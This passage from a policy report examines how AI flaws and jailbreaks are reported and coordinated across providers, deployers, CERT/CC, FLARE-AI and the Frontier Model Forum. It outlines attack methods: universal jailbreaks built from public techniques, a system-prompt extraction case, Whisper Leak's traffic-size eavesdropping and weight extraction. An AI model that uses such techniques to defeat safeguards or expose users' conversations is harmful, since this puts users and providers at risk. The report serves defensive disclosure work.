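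They don't mention an exception for application deployers. A provider could object that a deployer with thousands of employees is more likely to leak a jailbreak than a rival's safety team is. But deployers can carry out many mitigations without the jailbreak itself. The tutoring company could switch off a feature after learning only which model and what kind of request were involved.

Google objects to accepting jailbreak reports at all. In the policy that Piao and colleagues describe, Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full mitigation may be impossible. It has also said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. The claim about the user's session is plausible when the only result is a rude answer, but not when the answer helps the user attack other people.

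On long-term work, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 supports this, at least for narrow cases. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an AI filter that accompanies the model, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier is only a mitigation, but it shows that a specific report can be useful even without a complete solution.

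Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit testers. When OpenAI opened a biological bounty for its model GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News criticised the NDA. One wrote that the work interested them but that signing an NDA in this area was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many researchers stay away. But if a skilled tester declines to take part because of an NDA, the provider doesn't get their report, and they may publish the jailbreak instead.

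### Why Anthropic has two sets of terms for jailbreaks

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through its biological bounty. It gives accepted participants a free version of the model to test and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic then grades the answers against an internal rubric and decides alone whether the jailbreak qualifies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounty as covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too, but Anthropic's description of the scope mentions only biological threats.

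The cyber jailbreak programme pays nothing, but the reporter doesn't have to apply or sign an NDA, and can send the same jailbreak to every other vendor it affects. This is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure, and in the invented tutoring case it would have let the researcher contact the rival provider immediately. It is less certain whether "other affected vendors" includes companies that build on Fable 5. The researcher could argue that it does, because a software firm is a vendor to its own customers, but it would be safer to get a written answer first.

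Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing fits their explanation, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after a reported jailbreak led to a US export control order and, as CNAS (2026) recounts, Anthropic cut off public access to Fable 5. There may also be a safety reason for stricter terms in biology, because software makers can often patch a vulnerability that a model reveals, but nobody can quickly protect people against a new pathogen. That would justify keeping the questions and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a participant needs consent to tell another provider about the jailbreak.

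When Anthropic reports vulnerabilities in other people's software, it aims to share details much sooner, after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, or after a patch comes out. Participants in the biological bounty have no comparable date to rely on, though the two cases aren't equivalent, since a method for extracting weapons information carries different risks from a software flaw.

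### What the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework grades

A provider that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first, and companies have had no common scale for this. Alongside the cyber programme, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework. It wrote the draft with companies in its Glasswing partnership, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). All three host Claude for their own customers. Anthropic intends the scale to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms.

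The framework scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

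The grader adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The grader can raise the final level, for instance when no mitigation is likely soon, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the vulnerability, so an attacker would gain nothing from the jailbreak.

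None of the axes measures how many products are built on the model. Breadth refers to the attacks a jailbreak enables, so a jailbreak that works in a thousand companies' products could score the same as one that works only in Anthropic's own app. Anthropic's list of reasons to raise a score includes a critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, but this refers to software the jailbroken model could help someone attack. The list is open-ended, so a grader could still consider downstream products. The allergy flaw would get CJS-0, if anyone graded it at all, because it gives an attacker no new capability. A low CJS level therefore doesn't show that a hospital's product is safe.

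Scoring discoverability creates a further difficulty for multi-party disclosure. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. If the reporter warns many application deployers and one of them leaks the technique, its severity score could rise. This is sensible as a measure of current danger, but it can make a jailbreak look less urgent while its reporter is keeping it confidential, which is when a warning could do the most good.

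Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework but worry about who applies it. A company that advertises its model's resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to grade successful jailbreaks leniently. They want providers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A shared scale would make lenient grading easier to spot, but only if outsiders know enough about the jailbreak to grade it themselves.

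### Before submitting anything

A researcher loses most of their bargaining power on signing an NDA, so these checks should come first:

1. Read the current policy for the exact type of flaw, and save a dated copy. Anthropic, for example, can change its policy at any time but applies the old version to vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before the change. If the main programme excludes the flaw, look for a separate email address.
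2. List everyone who may need a warning, including other providers, hosting platforms and known integrators. Ask the provider in writing whether the terms allow reports to each of them. "Other affected vendors" may not include a hospital.
3. Find out when confidentiality ends and whether it continues after a fix. Check, too, whether the agreement covers flaws that the researcher found before signing. If the researcher has already reported the problem elsewhere, they should tell the provider so before accepting any terms.
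4. Check that the promise of legal protection covers the tests. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of policies that mentioned AI had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. A safe harbour for security research may not cover jailbreaks if the same policy excludes them, and Anthropic reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith.
5. Put the intended publication date in the report, along with the model version, the number of runs and the number of failures. If the provider wants more time or more secrecy, it then has to ask for it.

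In the hospital example, a bounty program would offer the researcher little, since the allergy flaw probably wouldn't qualify. If the researcher simply emails the invented letters to the model provider and signs no NDA, they are free to call the software firm the same afternoon.

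## When rival models share a flaw, who tells the other providers?

In the hospital example, another provider's model included the allergy in all 60 test summaries, so the researcher has only one model provider to email. If the other model had failed too, the flaw would have been transferable, and its provider would have needed the same test letters.

AI companies have many chances to make the same mistake because they work in similar ways. They train their models on much of the same public text and use related methods to teach them what to refuse, so one wording may get past several companies' safeguards. Their interfaces are also similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI, the organisation Gleave runs, has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. One of the two also tested four frontier models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two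 of those models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

A flaw that transfers between models follows CERT/CC's horizontal pattern, in which each provider must repair its own model. Such cases are rare in ordinary software but seem much more common among foundation models. Two models may also fail on the same input for different reasons, so one provider's mitigation may not help another. Each provider also has its own downstream customers, so if five providers share a flaw and each supplies 1,000 products (invented figures), 5,000 products depend on five separate repairs.

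The researcher can tell each provider, a coordinator can do it, or the first provider to hear can warn its rivals.

### When the researcher tells each provider

Two Microsoft researchers took the first route in 2025. Their paper, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), showed that someone watching encrypted internet traffic could often tell what a person was discussing with a chatbot. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is the size of the original plus a small constant. An internet provider, or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record the sizes of the pieces and the time between them, and these patterns differ by topic.

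McDonald and Bar Or tested one topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from sizes and timings alone.

For 17 of the 28 models, the researchers projected that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models were more resistant, but the classifiers still did better than chance on them. Microsoft cautions in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its blog post about the research, that results on real traffic could differ.

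All these services used the same encryption standard, TLS. It has always revealed the size of a message, so McDonald and Bar Or don't consider it faulty. Each company that streamed answers had to disguise the sizes itself, and some of these companies hadn't trained the models they ran. DeepSeek's R1 model was among the most exposed both on DeepSeek's own service and on Microsoft's, and DeepSeek could do nothing about the exposure on Microsoft's. A researcher who contacted only the companies that trained the models would have missed some of the hosting platforms that needed to act.

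McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. By 7 November, when Microsoft published the findings, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections. OpenAI adds random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. Microsoft copied this method on its Azure platform, and Mistral introduced something similar. Microsoft tested the Azure version and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there. These protections weaken the attack but don't stop it completely, as McDonald and Bar Or found with each of the three kinds of defence they evaluated.

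Other companies declined to act or didn't reply. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models were among the 17 most exposed, aren't on Microsoft's list of companies with protections, though the list may be incomplete. Microsoft also published its data-collection code and trained classifiers. Other companies can use them to test their own services, but eavesdroppers can also use them against any service that hasn't acted. Microsoft had waited roughly three times as long as CERT/CC's usual 45 days, so publishing the findings seems justified, but releasing working code at the same time is harder to defend.

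It probably helped that the report came from Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models and is an important partner to some of them. xAI had protected its users against Whisper Leak by early November 2025, but it sent only an automated response to the jailbreak report it had received from Barton-Cooper the month before. The reports also described different problems, and padding an answer with random text is easier than stopping a jailbreak. Still, an independent researcher can't count on the attention that Microsoft gets.

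Carlini and colleagues had already dealt with a similar flaw in 2024, when they recovered the final layer of weights from some of OpenAI's models. They combined an interface feature that revealed the model's scores for possible next words with one that let customers adjust those scores. Any provider offering both features had reason to check its own interface. Longpre and colleagues use this attack in the sample report for their form.

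Earlier that year, researchers at Ben-Gurion University had found another way to read information from the sizes of encrypted chatbot answers. They reported it through the bug bounty of Cloudflare, which hosts AI models and passes traffic to others. Cloudflare then added a mitigation for all customers of two of its AI services, so those customers didn't each have to find their own. But Whisper Leak later worked even on some services that grouped several words together before sending them, which is one defence against the earlier attack, so researchers had to contact the industry again.

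Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might want to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw, which could mean a day or more of filling in forms. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the first provider may not be free to contact the others.

### When a coordinator tells them

In 2025, two people separately reported jailbreaks that worked on several chat services with almost identical wording. CERT/CC notified the companies and, on 25 April, published one note about both jailbreaks (VU#667211). The table shows when each company heard, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

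| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in its vendor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Called it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for its chatbot Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |

Five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days before publication, while X had less than three weeks. CERT/CC doesn't explain the later notification dates. It may have learned only gradually which services the jailbreaks affected. Delaying publication would have given X more time but lengthened the embargo for everyone else.

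DeepSeek's reply shows how providers can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The company accepted that someone had bypassed its model's restrictions and promised to keep improving its protection. But it said the model hadn't leaked real information, because the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" (the hidden instructions a service gives its model) in the reported example were hallucinations. The vendor record therefore marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although CERT/CC lists its service as affected in the body of the same note.

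CERT/CC marks the other six companies "Unknown" and says it has no statement from them. But it also says in the note that various affected vendors, which it doesn't name, have provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. In an earlier CERT/CC note by Christopher Cullen, about a flaw in ChatGPT alone, the vendor record marked OpenAI "Unknown" even though OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and Cullen quoted a statement from its spokesperson. "Unknown" may therefore mean only that the company never completed its entry, so it's weak evidence that the company did nothing.

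Microsoft is missing from the vendor records, although CERT/CC lists its Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so it was an application deployer for this product. It may have heard about the jailbreaks from OpenAI or another contact. But if a company as large as Microsoft can be missing from the public record of a case, smaller companies that build on the same models have little chance of appearing in it.

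The machine-readable version of the note is even less useful to application deployers. The CERT Coordination Center's format for these files supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so companies listed as "Unknown" are left out. DeepSeek is the only vendor in the file, and its status for the first jailbreak is "not affected". A software firm that checked its suppliers by searching such files automatically would find no affected company. It would have to read the web page to learn that the jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

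CERT/CC calls its notes limited advisories because they mainly identify vendors rather than specific products. It gave no model versions for these jailbreaks, so a firm couldn't tell whether the version it used was affected or whether an update had helped. The record lists a CERT/CC number for the jailbreaks but no CVE ID.

The note was still worth publishing. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, but said the systemic weakness increased the risk of attack. An integrator who saw a jailbreak reported for only one model might switch to a competitor, but the note shows that this wouldn't have solved the problem. The integrator could instead limit what its product lets the model do, or add its own filter. CERT/CC also notified seven companies of the problem, so the two reporters didn't have to contact each one, and set a publication date that no single company controlled.

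### FLARE-AI's single form

AI researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. The answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form. On 1 July 2026, the team released FLARE-AI, an open-source website that lets a reporter fill in one form and choose who should receive it.

Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and groups that collect AI incidents. The systems varied widely:

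| What the reporting system offers or asks | Number out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Accepts reports about any company's AI | 8 |
| Has a way to share reports or coordinate with other organisations | 8 |
| Has a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Allows anonymous reports | 3 |
| Asks whether the flaw is public or soon will be | 2 |
| Gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |

The form for MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven. More information helps recipients investigate faster, but fewer people are likely to finish a long form. Recipients also said they need to know about publication plans to decide which reports to handle first, yet only CERT/CC and Google ask about them.

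A process for sharing reports may go unused. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They suggest that competition gives developers a reason to keep reports to themselves.

The consultation on the form ran from June to August 2025 and included 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, CERT/CC and bug bounty platforms. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They generally wanted a shorter form, while recipients of reports wanted a more detailed one. The participant list has groups for AI developers, coordinators, academics and incident databases, but none for companies that mainly build products on other firms' models, so those companies may have had little influence on the design.

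The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the website directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine whether the website treats the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next. The allergy flaw would probably start as a hazard and become an incident if it harmed a patient.

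Reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30. The optional fields cover steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics from repeated tests, evidence files and plans for publication. The researcher in the hospital example could enter the 22 failures in 60 runs and attach the invented letters.

FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a machine-readable report, in which each answer has a standard label that other software can recognise. The report's format, JSON-LD, can also link a model's name to its developer and version. Recipients' software can sort the report or convert it to their own format without anyone retyping it. Longpre and colleagues designed the reports to work with CVE records, CERT/CC's notes and several AI databases.

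The reporter can download the report and send it privately, without the website keeping a copy, or ask FLARE-AI to send it. The website preselects the developers of the models named in the report, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and the reporter makes the final choice. This works well if the reporter knows which models have the flaw. During the consultation, academics were unsure whether someone reporting a flaw in several models should select each one individually. Someone who has tested only two models also can't know whether to select a third.

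CERT/CC can help find the other affected providers. If the reporter selects CERT/CC as a recipient, the report goes into its case management platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where CERT/CC's staff and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at the same institute review it. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT's work and advised the FLARE-AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that the link to VINCE will let them examine a flaw across platforms, including ones the reporter hadn't considered. For transferable flaws, this could be more valuable than the form itself, because a form can send a report only to companies that somebody has thought of.

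It is less clear how much of this already works. In the paper, Longpre and colleagues describe a reporter choosing from dozens of recipients. At the launch, however, Zhu and colleagues called the website a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a report that the reporter had to download and send. Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures. Longpre and colleagues leave later research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker assessment or better coordination.

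They also leave supply chains to future work, including flaws that spread through fine-tuning, dependence on another company's API, or shared training data. In the hospital example, FLARE-AI could help the researcher reach the model provider and CERT/CC. But it has no way to identify the hospital's software firm or the other products built on the same model, so the researcher would still have to phone the firm.

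### When providers tell one another

The first provider to receive a report can warn its competitors directly. It knows more than an outsider about why its model failed, and it may already have a mitigation to share. The main organisation for sharing such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

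All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing between firms as voluntary and says that the Forum worked with the members' experts and lawyers to define its scope. The full agreement doesn't appear to be public. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, it covers three kinds of information:

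- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws include jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share information about who may be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

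The allergy flaw doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. "Exploitable flaws" might cover it if an attacker could use the layout deliberately, but an ordinary failure to summarise a letter is very different from the Forum's examples.

The Frontier Model Forum says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors. These accounts could both be true, since private sharing leaves little evidence for outsiders. It's hard to judge how often members use the channel, how quickly they warn each other, or whether a member has ever withheld something. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and publish information about how much they use it. They compare the practice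 to sharing crash data from self-driving cars.

The Forum's membership leaves out several important providers. Of the seven companies that CERT/CC notified about the two jailbreaks, only four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to it. A warning sent only to members would have missed DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which makes Grok. Mistral and xAI also deployed protections against Whisper Leak after Microsoft's researchers contacted the industry more widely. A provider that warns only the Forum could therefore miss companies that are willing to act.

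Application deployers probably benefit indirectly. If OpenAI learns about a jailbreak from Anthropic and blocks it in a model, every product built on that model becomes safer, even if its maker never hears about the problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run hosting platforms, so some hosts may learn of a flaw early. But the agreement, as publicly described, covers sharing between member firms and includes no duty to tell the integrators or operators that depend on them. A software firm therefore can't rely on the agreement to warn it while its supplier is working on a fix.

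Members may have good reasons to keep the group small, since fewer people could then leak a jailbreak and companies may share more if they trust that nobody will publish what they share. In a May 2026 brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing, and discusses exchanges with other sectors and governments. These measures could make members more willing to share, but an integrator would still need a separate warning about what to change in its product.

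A researcher who reports a flaw to one provider can't find out whether that provider shared the report with others. Anthropic's bounty terms, for example, allow it to pass on what participants submit, but a participant who hears nothing can't tell whether OpenAI already knows. If the terms allow the researcher to contact the other provider directly, doing so is safer than assuming that the Frontier Model Forum has.

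### Plans for a clearinghouse

Several groups have proposed a clearinghouse, a central organisation that would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. In March 2025, many of the people behind FLARE-AI called for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says the center would send standardised reports to the organisations a flaw affects. FLARE-AI now provides the standard report and handles some of the delivery.

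Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something more ambitious for jailbreaks. Their organisation would do four jobs:

1. Accept reports from users and researchers all year, after checking who they are.
2. Grade the severity of each jailbreak on a scale developed with the major AI companies, with help from outside specialists.
3. Notify every affected AI company and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the companies share mitigations.
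4. Pay and credit the reporter, support publication after the embargo, and publish statistics on how quickly companies fix their models.

Notifying every company at once would have helped in the CERT/CC case, where X heard 33 days after the first five companies. The clearinghouse could also store data for companies to train their filters on, so a company with few safety staff could benefit from another's work. Publishing each model's average time to a fix would put pressure on slow companies without revealing the jailbreaks.

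The list of recipients is less satisfactory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a report should reach every affected party, but they name only AI companies and governments in the third job. An application deployer might hear nothing until the embargo ends. The clearinghouse could send deployers a shorter notice without the prompts. Because the proposal concerns jailbreaks, the allergy flaw would need another route.

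Two US government plans might provide such an organisation or part of one. Carnegie Mellon University says that recent federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and that CERT/CC and FLARE-AI could be part of its reporting chain. It describes the clearinghouse as something still to be created. It's also unclear how far a cybersecurity body would deal with non-security flaws like the missing allergy.

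The other plan is a bill that Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer announced in June 2026. According to Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026), it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, which was still a proposal when Knight described it in July.

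Avijit Ghosh, who helped lead FLARE-AI, and his colleagues told Knight that the database would encourage developers to fix their systems and let users compare the safety of different ones. A software firm could use it to choose between two models, but it would help only people who consult it. Someone would still have to contact a provider whose model shares a newly discovered flaw, and Knight doesn't describe the bill as giving NIST that job.

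### Objections to a central organisation

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that managing a flood of reports, many of them not serious, is one of the main challenges for schemes like FLARE-AI. A form that can reach a dozen recipients makes the problem worse. If 100 people each send a mistaken report to 12 organisations, staff have to assess 1,200 copies. If all 100 go to one coordinator first, its staff can reject them before anyone else sees them. This is a good argument for central assessment, but the coordinator needs enough staff, which CERT/CC doesn't always have.

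Software could remove some duplicate reports. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that many reports might differ only slightly in their prompts or answers, and suggested grouping them by meaning instead of looking for exact copies. Checking reporters' identities, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would discourage junk reports but might also discourage useful ones, especially from employees or others who fear retaliation.

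Storing many unrepaired flaws in one place could also attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Their FLARE-AI avoids part of this problem by not storing reports centrally and by letting reporters control who gets them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse couldn't work that way, since it would have to grade jailbreaks, manage embargoes and host shared data. Anyone who broke into it could get working jailbreaks for several companies' models.

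But without a clearinghouse, the same information would sit in many companies' inboxes, some of them poorly protected. A clearinghouse could at least store working prompts separately from the general descriptions, and delete the prompts once nobody needed them to check a repair. A public database like the one in the House bill would need only the general descriptions, at least until the providers had acted.

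Companies also have to trust whoever runs the system. Chowdhury considers the backing of credible, authoritative organisations essential. A US government database would have more authority than a university website, but DeepSeek or Mistral might hesitate to give a foreign government details of unfixed flaws in their models. Longpre and colleagues point out that even defining a flaw involves judgements about how AI should behave. DeepSeek's answer to CERT/CC showed a mild disagreement of this kind, and disagreements over political bias or medical advice could be much sharper.

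Funding could also affect that trust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating AI companies, which stand to benefit from the reports, to pay for the bounties. But the clearinghouse would also grade those companies' failures and publish how long they took to repair them, and a company that disliked its results could threaten to leave. Government funding would reduce that pressure, though it would tie the service to public budgets. CERT/CC's jailbreak note, for instance, carries the name of its sponsor, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The clearinghouse would be more independent if companies owed fees set several years in advance, whatever their results, than if they made voluntary annual contributions.

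## Should application deployers be warned before the public?

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose might not tell application deployers about a flaw until the embargo ended. In the hospital example, the software firm could add its allergy check within days, while the model provider might take months to retrain the model. Until someone tells the firm, its product keeps producing summaries without the allergy warning. But the provider may have thousands of customers like this firm, and the flaw is unlikely to stay secret if they all know about it.

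### What a deployer can do without a fix

An early warning helps only if the deployer can act on it before the model provider has a fix. The table lists the main options.

| Mitigation | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | The work the feature was saving | The product does little else, or staff turn to an unapproved chatbot instead |
| Cut the model's permissions | Tasks the model used to finish alone | The harm comes from what the model writes, rather than what it does |
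| Filter inputs or outputs | Delays, and blocked requests that were harmless | An attacker rewords the request, or the error is something missing |
| Add human review | Staff time on every answer | Reviewers stop looking closely, or can't see what the model left out |
| Pin or change the model | Retesting the whole product | The other version has the flaw too, or the host retires it |
| Watch the logs | Storage, staff time and some privacy | Nobody kept logs, or the harm has already happened |

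Switching off one model can be easy if the product offers several. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to its coding assistant Copilot, business customers could use the model only after an administrator enabled it. The same setting would let an administrator turn that model off later and leave the others running. The hospital's product uses only one model, so without it the doctors would have to go back to reading whole letters.

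Cutting permissions works well against prompt injection because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. An agent that answers customers' emails can't send their data to a stranger if it can only write drafts for an employee to approve. Cutting permissions wouldn't help with the missing allergy, since the summarising model doesn't take any action.

Filters cause false alarms even when the model provider builds them. Anthropic trained a classifier to block a jailbreak of Fable 5 and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A small integrator would have fewer examples to train on and would probably do worse.

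Human review takes a lot of staff time at scale. If a hospital produces 400 summaries a day and a nurse spends three minutes checking each one (invented figures), the checks take 20 hours a day. The hospital may be able to sustain that for two weeks but not for six months, so it needs to know roughly when to expect a fix.

Pinning, or staying on a dated version of the model, helps when a newer version introduced the flaw, but only while the host still offers the old one. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) gave Copilot customers 29 days' notice that it would drop several models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

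Searching logs is the only option in the table that can help patients whose doctors have already read a defective summary. The software firm could search last month's summaries for missing allergies and ask the hospital to check those patients. But the firm may have chosen not to log the summaries.

Some deployers can do none of this. A company that resells a general chatbot under its own name may have no filter, no logs and no second model. An early warning helps that company very little and requires it to keep the flaw secret.

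### Why deployers should hear early

Householder and colleagues notify deployers late in the process because deployers can't install a patch before it exists. That reason is weaker for products built on foundation models. The software firm can compare summaries with the patient's record even if the provider never retrains the model, so waiting for a fix before warning the firm exposes patients to the flaw for no technical reason.

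Secrecy also protects people less when a flaw can cause harm without an attacker. Clinics will keep sending letters in the bad layout during the embargo, and the summaries will keep omitting allergies. Even for jailbreaks, an embargo protects only against people who haven't found the technique yet, and users post many jailbreaks on social media.

Deployers can also help test the fix. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, notes that distributors who receive a patch early can test it in many environments and report problems before its release. If the software firm could try the corrected model early, it might catch a problem such as a changed allergy heading before the hospital lost its warnings.

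Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that limited embargoes in cybersecurity let researchers share findings privately with affected parties while the vendor worked on a fix. They want AI companies to return to that norm. A firm whose patients could be hurt by a flaw seems as clearly affected as a rival model provider.

### Leaks, favouritism and false alarms

The main objection is that someone will leak. Suppose that each of n recipients independently leaks with probability p during the embargo. All of them keep the secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

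| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 20 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | Over 99% |

The values of p are guesses, because leaks are hard to count. p depends on how long the embargo lasts and how many employees at each company see the warning. The table also assumes that recipients leak independently, which is a strong assumption. If all 100 recipients use the same ticketing service, and the warning can leak only through a break-in there, the chance of a leak is the chance of that one break-in. For the same p, shared causes like this make a leak somewhere less likely than the table suggests, but make many leaks at once more likely.

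Most leaks don't require bad intent. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* gives examples such as an email copied to the wrong person and someone who talks too much at a conference. A deployer can also reveal a flaw by mitigating it. If fifty medical products added an allergy check in the same week, an observant competitor could guess the flaw.

A leak effectively ends the embargo, so anyone planning early warnings should write the public notice before sending them. CERT/CC doesn't recommend punishing leakers, although participants can choose whom to work with next time.

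Early warnings also favour some customers over others. A provider knows its large customers and probably has a phone number for their security teams, but it may have only account and credit card details for a small firm that supplies one hospital. If the provider warns only the large customers, they get safer products and perhaps a sales advantage over the small firm. CERT/CC and Householder and colleagues both worry about how to choose fairly whom to warn.

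Warning no deployers early isn't obviously fairer than warning only some. If a firm could have acted on a warning but didn't get one, its patients would face the same danger as other firms' patients, and no other patient would be safer. A better response to the unfairness is to choose recipients by a public criterion, such as whether their product's failure could injure someone.

False alarms are the least discussed objection to warning deployers first. A researcher may have blamed the wrong layer, or the model provider may find that the failure is much rarer than the report suggested. By then, some deployers will have switched off useful features. After several false alarms, staff will start to ignore even accurate warnings. Waiting for the provider to confirm each report would prevent most false alarms, but a slow provider could then keep everyone else uninformed. If a failure could injure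 people, an outside expert could repeat the tests and confirm it instead.

### Comparing the harm avoided with the harm of a leak

These considerations fit into a simple rule. Let b be the harm that an average deployer would avoid before publication if someone warned it, minus what the deployer spends on acting. Let H be the extra harm that a leak would cause. If the only possible leaks come from the n deployers, warning them does more good than harm when

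n × b > (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × H

The value of b depends on whether someone reads the warning, whether the report is correct, and what the deployer can change. If the deployer can't change anything, b is zero or less, and the deployer shouldn't be on the list.

When n × p is small, the chance of a leak is approximately n × p, and dividing both sides by n leaves b > p × H. For a short list, this condition therefore applies to each deployer separately. If a deployer has a 1% chance of leaking, a warning should let it avoid more than a hundredth of the harm that a leak would do.

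Each extra recipient on a long list adds less risk, because a leak is already likely. If each recipient independently has probability p of leaking, adding one more to a list of n raises the chance of a leak by p(1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the first recipient adds one percentage point and the 101st adds only about 0.37, so keeping that company off the list protects very little. This favors either a short list or a public notice over a secret shared among several hundred companies. Householder and colleagues came to a similar view from experience.

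Someone else may also discover or leak the flaw. If the chance of this is L, the right-hand side is multiplied by 1 − L, because the deployers' leaks matter only when the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret.

In the hospital example, suppose that 50 firms sell medical summaries built on the same model. Without a warning, each firm's summaries would cause an average of 0.1 serious allergic reactions before publication. Suppose also that 60% of the firms, if warned, would add a check in time, and that the check would have negligible cost and prevent all the reactions from their summaries. (All these figures are invented.) The warning would then prevent 50 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3 reactions.

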